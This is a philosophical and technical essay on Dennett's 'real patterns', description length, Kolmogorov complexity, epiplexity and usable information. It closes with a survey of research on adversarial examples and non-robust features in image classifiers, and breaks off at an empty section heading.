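The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which report the same facts in different ways. Dennett thinks this comparison is flawed, because Jones and Brown sometimes place opposite bets. He imagines that each man wins some of these bets, with no pattern in the results that either could use to improve his system. Who wins a particular bet is still an objective fact, but neither man's wins show that the other's pattern is unreal.

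There is good reason to accept both patterns in such a case, because each carries information that the other lacks, whatever Jones and Brown prefer. Suppose each man is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent. They then agree on 82% of the dots, and where they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. Where they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Someone who knew both patterns could therefore bet heavily when they agreed and not bet when they disagreed.

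### Computing power and interests

Computing power affects which patterns an observer needs. Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life. To predict its next move from the rule of the game, someone would have to update a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly 10¹⁸ updates. Someone who recognises the arrangement as a chess computer only has to work out a good move. The cell-by-cell method was impractical in 1991, but today's largest supercomputers, which perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, could probably manage it. Whether that method is practical depends on the machine, but anyone can check that looking for a good move still takes far fewer steps.

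Interests affect which questions people ask. Chemists draw the periodic table in different ways, and a few elements can go in more than one place depending on which properties matter. Ladyman also quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who defined a material particle as a body so small that, "for the purposes of our investigation", we can neglect the distances between its parts, so a planet can be a particle for some purposes.

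Ladyman replies that although Maxwell mentions purposes, the world determines which model works. An investigator can treat the Earth as a point to find the length of the year, but not to predict the tides, because the tides arise from the difference in the Moon's pull on different parts of the Earth. The investigator chooses which of these to study, but treating the Earth as a point will not yield tides whatever the purpose. Classical mechanics similarly fails for electrons in atoms, however convenient it would be.

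Sometimes neither the purpose nor the world determines an exact boundary. The number of tectonic plates depends on how geologists define a plate, though they agree about the major ones. Ladyman says that anyone who tried to locate a plate's edge to the millimetre would show complete ignorance of the subject.

### Physically possible perspectives

Ladyman and Lorenzetti quote an earlier version of Ladyman and Ross's definition, which requires a real pattern to be projectible "under at least one physically possible perspective". Ladyman's reason for mentioning perspectives, which may look like a concession to subjectivity, is that no agent can model the whole universe, since the model would have to include a complete description of the agent.

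An agent with a million bits of memory would generally need all of them to record the state of that memory, leaving none for anything else. It could use fewer only if the memory's contents were regular enough to compress. Real scientists therefore model a part of the universe and assume that they can ignore most of the rest, including their own effects on it. They also need a channel that carries information about the system to them, and internal states to compute with.

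A perspective in this sense is a position from which something could gather information and make calculations. Nobody has to occupy it, and a machine without opinions or interests could occupy it as well as a person could. A pattern inside a distant star can be real even if no one ever goes near it, as long as the laws of physics allow something to track it.

Creţu argues that this requirement is both too restrictive and too liberal. It is too restrictive because Ladyman and Ross rely on current physics to tell them which perspectives are possible, and current physics may be wrong. Physicists at first regarded antimatter as impossible, even after Paul Dirac had predicted it. But this objection applies to today's list of possible perspectives. If "physically possible" means what the laws of nature really allow, then positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons, were real patterns all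 along, and the physicists who ruled them out were mistaken.

Creţu finds the requirement too liberal because it admits tables and chairs alongside positrons. Ladyman and Ross accept that tables are real, but they distinguish patterns by how widely they can be measured. An instrument could detect electrons almost anywhere in the universe, giant pandas only in a few small regions, and tables at even fewer places and scales. This distinction doesn't separate human artefacts from natural kinds as sharply as she wants. However, a table still supports a plate when nobody is thinking about it, so its being made by people seems a poor reason to call it less real.

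### Choosing the variables

Sensors and interests together determine which variables an observer starts with. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, show how much then depends on the world. Physicists describe a gas by a few large-scale quantities, such as pressure and volume. Each combination of values is a *macrostate*, which covers an enormous number of molecular arrangements. Shalizi and Moore object to some physicists' view that macrostates, and the entropy defined from them, express our ignorance about the molecules, because it implies that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. But if macrostates were purely objective, there should be only one correct set of them, whereas physicists successfully describe the same system at several levels.

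Their solution begins with an observer who chooses some variables and records them over time. Two histories, h and h′, belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer might record in future:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′).

Causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that predicts those variables as well as the full record does. The grouping is unique, apart from cases with zero probability. The states also have the Markov property, which means that given the present state, earlier ones do not help predict the next.

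For example, take an endless row of dots that alternates between ten black and ten white, with no noise. An observer who looks only at the colour of the latest dot can predict the next one correctly nine times in ten. If she also counts the dots since the last change of colour, she is always right. She therefore needs twenty causal states, ten for the positions in a black bar and ten for those in a white one. A second observer records only whether each dot differs from the one before. He needs ten states, since black and white bars look the same to him. Once each observer has chosen what to record, the row of dots determines how many states he or she needs.

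The same procedure can show that a physicist's variables are incomplete or too detailed. A magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was in before, so a physicist can't predict it from the present field alone, but can from the present field and the magnetisation together. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules look the same either way round. A physicist who recorded which end pointed up would find that this was random and could drop it without losing predictive power.

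Shalizi and Moore also compare levels of description. Specifying the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of these, or 87%, help to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the state of the molecules takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of those help to predict their state a nanosecond later. The physics determines both percentages once someone has chosen the variables and the time steps. Measurements of the gas's pressure and energy taken a year apart would have no predictive value.

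Shalizi and Moore conclude that the answers to our questions depend on the world, but that nothing in the world makes any questions the right ones to ask. This may slightly overstate the observer's freedom to choose. They say nobody knows why temperature is a good variable for almost everything when many others work only for particular materials. If some variables allow good predictions across systems with very different parts, an observer who starts with other variables may have a reason to adopt them that has little to do with taste.

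### Pluralism, perspectives and Kant

Several philosophical views give observers a larger role than Ladyman does. He cites John Dupré as a pluralist who accepts multiple incompatible scientific images of the world. People with different interests can classify the same things differently. A botanist groups tomatoes with fruit, which supports predictions about seeds, and a cook groups them with vegetables, which supports predictions about stews. These groupings are easy to combine, but some scientific models seem to conflict. For example, engineers treat an iron bar as continuous matter, while solid-state physicists treat it as a lattice of separate atoms.

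Ladyman accepts that no single theory covers everything, but he argues that the relations between domains follow regular patterns. For example, ray optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines, works when the wavelength is small compared with the objects the light meets. Otherwise, light spreads around edges in ways that wave optics predicts. Wave optics explains why ray optics works and where it fails. Where scientists have found such a connection, there is little reason to call the two pictures incompatible. They have not found one everywhere. Whether they always could is an open question, on which Ladyman and pluralists like Dupré disagree.

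Creţu aims to defend perspectival realism, the view that scientific knowledge always comes from a historical and cultural position but is still about a world that exists independently of us. It is hard to say what a realist is committed to on this view. Creţu's answer is that scientists can establish that a pattern is genuine before they have a theory of what it is. Physicists identified positrons from tracks in cloud chamber photographs, and had two rival theories of them, as holes in a sea of electrons or as excitations of a field. They later abandoned the hole theory but still accepted that positrons exist. Astronomers likewise sorted stars by the fat, thin and fluted patterns in their spectra before they knew what those patterns meant.

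These are good examples of patterns that survived a change of theory. As Creţu acknowledges, they don't show that the patterns were independent of all theory, because nobody could have recognised a positron track without some assumptions about particles and cloud chambers. The rival theorists shared those assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had started from different ones.

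Gładziejewski puts the patterns closer to the observer, by treating everyday objects as structures in sensory data. He describes this account as having a Kantian flavour. How far someone can compress those data is an objective, mathematical matter, so nobody can choose which patterns the data contain. But a brain in a vat that received exactly the same signals as a normal person would find the same patterns. Gładziejewski accepts the consequence that a door in the vat's virtual world is as real as an ordinary door. The data cannot reveal what fills the door's role, which might be wood in one case and a data structure on a computer in the other.

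On this view, patterns are relative to a stream of data. A bat and a person in the same room receive different streams, so they could have different real patterns without either being wrong, although the same walls and furniture constrain both. The view explains well how a learner acquires its ontology, but it is less helpful for deciding whether two learners have found the same thing, because neither stream alone is enough to compare their patterns with a common source. Triangulation helps here, since the bat's echoes and the person's eyesight may lead them to the same obstacle.

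### Does anything go?

Even if every pattern is relative to something, it does not follow that anyone can have whatever patterns they like. Dennett answers a related worry, that the success of talk about beliefs is only agreement among the people who use it, by comparing two maps. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, which is useful to drivers in Kansas. The value of a map is therefore relative to a place and a purpose, but preferring the road map will not keep the sailor off the rocks.

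Not every combination of real things is a further real thing. In *Emerging into the Rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson discuss the trout-turkey, an object made up of a trout and a turkey. They accept a higher-level entity as real if it takes part in relationships that are novel and that screen off lower-level details. For example, the motion of water molecules affects whether a kettle boils, but once someone knows the temperature, further details about individual molecules make no difference to the prediction. Franklin and Robertson argue that trout-turkeys do not meet these conditions. It is hard to see what anyone could predict about a trout-turkey that they could not predict from the trout and the turkey separately, so nobody gains anything by treating the pair as a single object.

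The choice of description language raises a harder version of the worry. Anyone who has already seen a random frame of 900 dots can design a language that describes it in one bit. If a pattern were real whenever some possible observer had a short description of it, every frame would contain a real pattern, and the compression test would exclude nothing.

Dennett doesn't name the frames because a language has to work for any frame that might turn up, and the same reason applies here. If we specify the observer's language before the data arrive, a one-bit name for one frame will almost certainly not help describe the next. A claim about what is compressible for that observer can then be false, even if the observer believes it.

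## How compressibility depends on the learner

Even if people fix a language before the data arrive, they still have to choose one. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this choice can change the length of the shortest description. It is about *reference machines*, the programming languages or computers relative to which people measure description length. For any two universal reference machines U and V, apart from some wasteful ones, there is a constant c such that

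|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x on machine U. The constant depends on the two machines but not on x. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered the theorem independently in the 1960s.

### One machine runs another's programs

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses Lisp and Python as an example. Suppose a string has a short program in Python, but the available computer runs only Lisp. A programmer can write a Python interpreter in Lisp and attach the Python program to it. The combined program prints the string and is longer than the Python program by the length of the interpreter. The same interpreter works for every string, so a string's complexity in Lisp can exceed its complexity in Python by at most that length. A Lisp interpreter written in Python gives a limit in the other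 direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The theorem excludes wasteful machines because the program attached to an interpreter has to stay roughly its original length. Bédard mentions a universal machine that accepts programs only as rows of ones, where the number of ones encodes the program. A 20-bit program would take more than a million ones on this machine. The extra length grows with the length of the program, so no constant can bound it.

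Kolmogorov expected the constant to be small in practice. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff 2004) quotes a passage in which he supposed that estimates from different reasonable machines would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, and concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is almost uniquely defined. The novel has a few million characters, so even at one bit per character, a difference of 500 bits would be well under a thousandth of the total. His estimate may be optimistic for everyday programming languages, whose interpreters often run to megabytes, although a minimal interpreter can be much shorter.

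Even a few hundred bits matter for a frame of 900 dots. When the noise is 25%, Dennett's stripes save only 170 bits on the exceptions, so a change of language could easily eliminate the saving. It could also change which of two rival patterns gives the shorter description, as it did for Jones and Brown.

Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that it is always possible to build a machine that reverses the order of two strings' complexities. For example, a machine could print a particular random frame whenever its input begins with 0, and run the rest of the input as an ordinary program whenever it begins with 1. On this machine, the frame has a complexity of one bit, and every other string's complexity is at most one bit higher than on an ordinary machine. The theorem still holds for this pair of machines, with a constant of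 about 900. The information in the frame is now built into the machine, so it isn't counted in the length of the program.

Delahaye and Zenil hoped to exclude such machines by finding a set of natural ones that agree. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines of a very small size and all 256 cellular automata of the simplest kind, and counted how often each group produced each three-bit string. Strings with short programs should turn up often. Both groups produced 000 and 111 most often, then 010 and 101, and then the other four. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. Strings that are reversals or colour-swapped versions of each other count as equally complex, which leaves only three classes to rank, and two random rankings of three classes agree one time in six.

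Choosing the simplest reference machine doesn't solve the problem either. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, notes that this requires a measure of simplicity for machines, which in turn requires a reference machine. He considers using physics instead, so that the simplest program is the one that takes the least energy to run. But if physicists choose their theories partly for simplicity, the regress starts again.

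The choice matters less with more data, because c stays the same while the savings add up. In a language poorly suited to stripes, stating them might take 1,000 bits instead of eight. Using the stripes to describe one frame with 25% noise would then save nothing overall, but using them to describe six such frames together would save bits. For an endless sequence, if the complexity per symbol converges, it converges to the same limit on every machine, because c divided by the number of symbols tends to zero.

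### Scrambled images

The order in which someone records data is also part of the description language. Suppose someone takes a large set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images and applies one random rearrangement of the 784 pixel positions to every image. People would see only static, but anyone who knew the rearrangement could recover the images perfectly.

A *fully connected* network should learn as well from the scrambled images as from the originals. Each unit in its first layer multiplies every pixel by a separate weight and adds up the results, regardless of which pixels are neighbours. If the pixels at positions 5 and 300 swap places, the network can do the same calculation with their weights swapped. Neither arrangement has an advantage as long as the random starting weights and the training rule treat all positions alike, though individual training runs will differ by chance.

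In a *convolutional* network, by contrast, each unit takes input from a small patch, perhaps three pixels by three, and units in different places share the same weights. If the network learns to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect the same edge anywhere. This is a useful inductive bias for ordinary images, in which objects keep their shape when they move and neighbouring pixels tend to be related. In the scrambled images, only about one in 200 pairs of originally adjacent pixels is still adjacent. An edge becomes a set of scattered dots, whose arrangement depends on where the edge was. The convolutional network loses its advantage, although the data contain the same regularities as before.

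There are 784! possible rearrangements, so stating one of them takes at most

log₂(784!) ≈ 6,413 bits.

An uncompressed image at eight bits per pixel takes 6,272 bits, so specifying the rearrangement takes about as many bits as sending one extra image. The sender specifies it only once for the whole dataset, which adds about a tenth of a bit per image across 60,000 images. If a description that uses the original layout saves 100 bits per image over one that doesn't, the total saving exceeds the bits needed to specify the rearrangement by the 65th image.

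In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues prove a related bound for observers with limited computing time. Any reversible transformation of the data increases its description length by at most the length of the program that undoes the transformation, plus a constant, as long as the observer has time to run that program. Here the program only has to look up 784 positions for each image, which takes almost no time.

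The bound covers the bits needed to state the rearrangement, but not the work of discovering it. Someone with many scrambled images could probably discover most of it by finding which pixels tend to have similar brightness and placing them next to each other. A standard convolutional network has no step that does this, and it will perform worse until someone adds a component in front to do it, however few bits the rearrangement takes.

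If two people differ only in their languages and disagree about whether a pattern saves bits, a large enough dataset will usually settle the disagreement. Each can adopt the other's language for a fixed number of extra bits, and a regularity that keeps saving bits as the data grow will eventually save more than that. With only a few images, both may be right, each relative to their own language.

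### A short program that is too hard to find

Differences in computing power can create a gap between learners that more data do not close. A secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. No efficient algorithm without the seed can distinguish this string from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but most cryptographers believe they do.

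Suppose a generator turns a seed of 256 bits into a million bits. The generator and the seed together form a short program for the output, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. A learner with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every possible one. But there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, and a computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them a second would take, on average, roughly 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe to find the right one.

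Finzi and colleagues prove that an efficient observer without the seed can save almost nothing. On average, such an observer needs more than

n − 2 − nε

bits to describe n bits of output, where ε is the negligible advantage that an efficient algorithm can have. Someone who knows the seed needs only the seed and the fixed program for the generator.

Pseudorandom output is a much worse obstacle than scrambled pixels because it contains nothing that an efficient learner can use to find the seed, whereas scrambled images contain evidence about how to unscramble them. The number of bits cannot explain the difference, since the seed is much shorter than the 6,413 bits that describe how the pixels were scrambled. Giving the learner a longer interpreter, or even the generator's code, would not help. Someone who knew the seed could tell the learner, but nobody could have built the seed into the learner's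 language before it was chosen. If each string comes from a new seed, each one adds almost another million bits to the gap between the learner and someone who knows the seeds.

A program that already contains the seed runs quickly, so a limit on running time does not rule it out. Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by considering all the strings the generator might produce, each with its probability. The observer must choose a program that does well on average over the possible seeds.

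### Information that a learner can use

Claude Shannon's information theory ignores limits on what an observer can compute. If X carries information about Y, it does so whether or not anyone can extract it, and processing X cannot add to that information. Encrypted messages can therefore carry a lot of information about an enemy's plans, as long as the key is much shorter than the messages. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) uses this case to motivate a measure of information that depends on what an observer can compute.

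Let V be the set of predictors that a learner can use. Define H_V(Y) as the lowest average number of bits that any predictor in V needs to encode Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average number when it does see X. The *usable information* from X to Y is then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as an observer-relative generalisation of Shannon information. If V contains every possible function, the two are equal. With a smaller V, decrypting a message can increase the usable information but not the Shannon information.

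This can also happen without encryption. Suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Together, the switches carry one bit of information about whether the lamp is lit. A learner that can only give each switch a weight and add the weights up can do no better than guess, because turning on the first switch lights the lamp half the time and puts it out the other half. The usable information for this learner is therefore zero. Adding a third input that records whether the switches match lets the learner obtain essentially the whole bit, even though that input is calculated from the first two.

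*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network's representation may also contain a lot of information about a variable Y in a highly nonlinear form, so that a simple predictor can use little of it. Usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from which. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known method efficiently recovers them from their product on an ordinary computer.

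Finzi and colleagues see two shortcomings in this measure. It restricts the predictors a learner can use but not the time it takes to find a good one. It also measures only how predictable the data are, not how much the learner had to acquire to predict them.

### Epiplexity

Their own measure is called *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. It adds a time limit T to the two-part description length. Among all probabilistic programs P that run within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

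|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over the data X. The epiplexity S_T(X) is |P*|, the length of the best program. The *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X) is the second term for that program, the number of bits that still look random.

Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns equal probabilities to both outcomes. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 is low in both. Secure pseudorandom output looks like coin tosses to an efficient observer. Epiplexity is large only when longer programs keep improving the predictions by enough to offset their extra length.

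Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. They can use prequential coding and count the regret, the excess bits that a network needs before it reaches its final performance:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)],

where Zᵢ is the i-th batch of data, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph of the network's loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

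Suppose a network learns to predict striped frames with 10% noise, needing 900 bits per frame before training and 422 at the end. If the excess of 478 bits halves with every frame, it adds up to 956 bits. In a second network, whose excess shrinks by only a tenth with every frame, it adds up to 4,780. Both networks end up with the same predictions, but the second uses five times as many excess bits to learn the stripes. In a language designed for them, the stripes take eight bits to describe. Over 1,000 frames, the second network's total description is less than 1% longer than the first's.

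The prequential method is only approximate, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result need not be an upper bound on anything. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use *requential coding*, in which a student network learns from examples generated by a teacher network. The sender and receiver both have the student, so sending each example takes roughly the number of bits by which the student's probabilities fall short of the teacher's. If the student already agrees with the teacher, the example takes very few bits, however random it looks. This gives an actual code for the trained student, with a known running time, but it usually takes two to ten times as long to compute as the prequential estimate. The prequential estimates are typically several times larger, though the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

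The estimate changes with the observer. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses an approximation by Zhang and Levin in which the observer has a fixed set of nonlinear features and learns only how to combine them linearly. For a given total variation, this measure favours data whose variation is spread more evenly across the features. The result therefore depends on the choice of features.

### What networks find easy

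Finzi and colleagues tested their measure on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, with a rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes eight bits. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps.

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
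|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached its best predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | Maximal | None measured |
| 54 | Continued to improve slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short, and a program that applies any of them predicts the final row exactly. It has to update 64 cells 48 times, or 3,072 updates in all, which is trivial for a laptop. Rule 30's output was therefore effectively random for these networks, but would not be for every observer with the same computing power. The experiment measures the limitations of this kind of network as well as the difficulty of the data.

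One of those limitations is the number of steps a network can take in succession. A *recurrent* network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, so it can tell whether the string has an odd number of ones by flipping a single bit whenever it reads a one. A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, processes its input symbols in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot take more successive steps on a longer string unless it writes out intermediate results and reads them back.

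In a second experiment with rule 54, one transformer predicted the final row directly, and another, which the paper calls looped, wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct version did better. Its epiplexity rose with its computing budget, probably because it learned to recognise more of the moving shapes that the rule produces and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain budget, the looped version suddenly did better, and both its total description length and its epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think that it had learned to apply the rule step by step. They infer both explanations from the description lengths and did not inspect the networks to confirm them. If they are right, the weaker learner needs an ontology of moving shapes and collisions that the stronger one does not.

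Learners can also acquire methods that the process that generated the data didn't use. In another test, the data came from random tables that contained, for each of eight symbols, a row of probabilities for the next symbol. The networks were given each table with some rows missing and had to predict a sequence generated from the full table. They learned to use the rows they had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program that generated the data never had to estimate anything. Epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when the networks were given all of them or none, because they needed both methods only when some were missing.

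The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games, with the moves either before or after the final position. The two versions contain the same information, so a learner without computational limits would find them equally complex. For the transformers, the version that began with the final position was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two versions did not differ. After further training, both groups of networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the final position first were better at judging which side was ahead. This is consistent with their having learned more about chess positions, although two tasks are limited evidence.

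Of the natural datasets compared, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was effectively random for the networks, mostly because exact pixel values are unpredictable. But the ranking depends on how the data is encoded. In estimates for larger datasets, replacing pixels with a learned vocabulary of image patches raised the epiplexity of images considerably.

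### Fixed costs and growing costs

A difference between two learners lengthens the disadvantaged learner's description of the data by at most a fixed amount if someone can write a translation program before seeing the data and that learner has the resources to run it. Differences in programming language and pixel order meet both conditions. The program may be long, but the learner needs it only once, so the length it adds per image or frame falls towards zero as the number of images or frames grows.

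A secret seed fails the first condition, because no program written in advance can contain it. With Rule 30, a learner can fail the second. The translation, applying the rule 48 times, takes very few bits to describe, but a network that cannot carry out enough successive steps gains nothing from it. Giving the learner more time or letting it write out its work can close this kind of gap, but a longer description would make no difference.

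Memory can also be the limiting resource. Suppose a learner sees random strings of 1,000 bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Stating the subset takes only 1,000 bits. A learner that can store about a thousand examples, roughly a million bits, can find it by solving a set of equations. But Ran Raz proved in 2018, in a result that Finzi and colleagues cite, that if a learner's memory grows more slowly than the square of the string's length, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially. More data eventually helps such a learner, but for long strings it would need more than anyone could collect.

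The computation needed to translate between two forms of data can also be bounded in one direction only. Anyone with the key can encrypt a message quickly, but an eavesdropper without the key cannot decrypt it. Finzi and colleagues found a milder version of this with eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe is easy to run forwards and hard to reverse. A transformer reached the theoretical minimum number of bits when it predicted the later row from the earlier one, but stayed above the minimum when it predicted the earlier row from the later one, although both tasks used the same two rows.

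## Patterns that only some learners find

A shortage of memory or of successive steps can keep a pattern from one learner and leave it open to another. It is tempting to think that such a pattern is less real than one that everybody can find. The argument for this has two premises:

1. A fully real pattern is open to every capable observer.
2. Some capable observers cannot find this pattern.

If both premises are true, the pattern is not fully real. But whether they are both true depends on what "capable" means. If it means "equipped to find this pattern", premise 1 is trivially true and premise 2 contradicts itself. If it means "generally competent", like an experienced radiologist or a network that classifies photographs well, premise 2 is often true, but premise 1 is no longer obvious.

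Something like premise 1 has a long history. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, mentions John Locke's distinction between primary qualities such as shape, which people can detect by both sight and touch, and secondary qualities such as colour, which they normally detect by only one sense. Locke's followers thought the mind projects secondary qualities onto things. Buckner also gives a good counterexample to premise 1. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that most people lack, so plumage that looks plain and dark to people may have strong contrasts for another bird. Biologists may need these contrasts to explain why a mating display works, and an ornithologist with the right camera can measure them, so it would be odd to call them less real because human eyes cannot detect them.

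Counting observers also gives strange results. Suppose only one of ten networks finds a pattern. An engineer who made ninety copies of that network would raise the proportion to 91 in 100 without changing the data or the number of bits the pattern could save.

The tests of compression and prediction do not require understanding, just as a thermometer does not need understanding to track temperature. A neural network could therefore count as an observer by these tests even if it understands nothing. Whether large neural networks can genuinely understand is a separate question, which the University of Arizona lists among the subjects of the 2026 MIT Press volume on real patterns.

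### Three ways to miss a pattern

A learner may be unable to represent a pattern at all. A learner that can only weight its inputs and add them up will never predict the lamp with two switches, however many examples it sees.

A learner may also be able to represent a pattern but fail to find it in training. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network may learn to detect grass rather than the animals' shape, although it would have learned the shape from photographs of cows on beaches and in barns.

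A learner may also be able to find a pattern only by doing a huge amount of calculation. One common type of neural network that processes photographs does about four billion multiplications per image. A person could do the same calculation by hand, but at one multiplication a second it would take more than 120 years.

Premise 2 is strictly true only of the learner that cannot represent the pattern. With better photographs, the network could have found the shape of a cow, and a patient enough person would finish the multiplication. In all three cases, changing the learner, its training or its resources could remove the obstacle without changing the pattern. This is a reason to attribute the failure to the learner.

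### Photographs with the wrong labels

The best-known patterns that networks find and people miss come from research on *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. In a famous case, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda led a network to classify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks were responding to genuine regularities in photographs, whereas many researchers attributed such errors to high-dimensional data or accidents of the training set.

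They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if on average it points to the right class:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an opponent has made the most harmful small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

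A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. For example, suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.2, and small changes to the pixels can move it by 0.5. An opponent can then lower it to −0.3, so that the feature points to the wrong class on average.

To find out whether such features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a target class for each image, changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network put the image in that class, and relabelled the image to match, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They did the same with a selection of larger photographs from ImageNet.

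| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new class for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new class for all images of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a learner that relied on visible shapes would have learned to give every dog the same wrong label and scored close to zero. With random classes, traces of the visible shapes may have helped a little, and Gabriel Goh measured a small effect like this.

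Other networks could learn the features too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a single network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these images. People may also be able to detect some of what networks respond to. Buckner describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images and other adversarial examples and asked which label a computer would choose. People did better than chance on most of the images.

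Researchers have since reproduced the relabelling result, but a companion experiment has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues also made images that contained mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on them produced a network that resisted attacks well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. Under attack, its network trained on the robust images was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly to withstand attacks.

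Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are useful in general. They extracted these features from networks trained with labels and used them to train other networks without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches of an image or removing noise. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what these networks had learned. On the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, non-robust features gave 64.5% of the usual accuracy when networks trained with labels, but only 14.1% when they trained by removing noise. For robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

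Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it works under every training method T, and score it by its worst result:

usefulness of g = minimum over T of U(g, T),

where U(g, T) is the accuracy that method T achieves with feature g. They also divide each accuracy by what the method achieves with ordinary images, so that a method that is poor at everything does not drag every feature down.

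This is premise 1 in mathematical form, and it has the same problem. If we add a learner with a black-and-white camera, the score for colour drops to the level of chance, although colour still helps every other learner to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones. The experiment is better evidence about how networks train, because training without labels does little to make a network keep a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting those labels. The networks may still be able to represent the features, since the results show only that these methods do not find them by training. Agreement between very different methods would still be *evidence* that a feature does not come from any one method.

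Some adversarial examples, called adversarial bugs by Crawford and colleagues, exploit no regularity in the data. To detect these bugs, the researchers train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting values. If the alteration also changes the other networks' answers, it has probably changed a feature of the data. If it fools only the attacked network, it has probably exploited a blind spot in that network. In one test, the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, while those designed to fool only one network kept it 4% of the time and usually returned to the correct label. Weak attacks tended to exploit blind spots, and stronger ones mainly used features of the data. The method assumes that networks with different starting values learn much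 the same features, so if only one network had learned a feature, the method could mistake it for a blind spot.

How a network stores features may also matter. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. If three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, raising one by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. Small changes to an image can therefore disturb features they would not otherwise affect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this overlap is at least part of the cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledges that nobody can change superposition directly in real models and measure the effect.

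*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. It proposes that a network trained to withstand attacks drops its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In a synthetic dataset with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. If this is right, a feature can belong to the data even though representing it makes a particular learner more vulnerable to attack.

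### Lens flare and other artefacts

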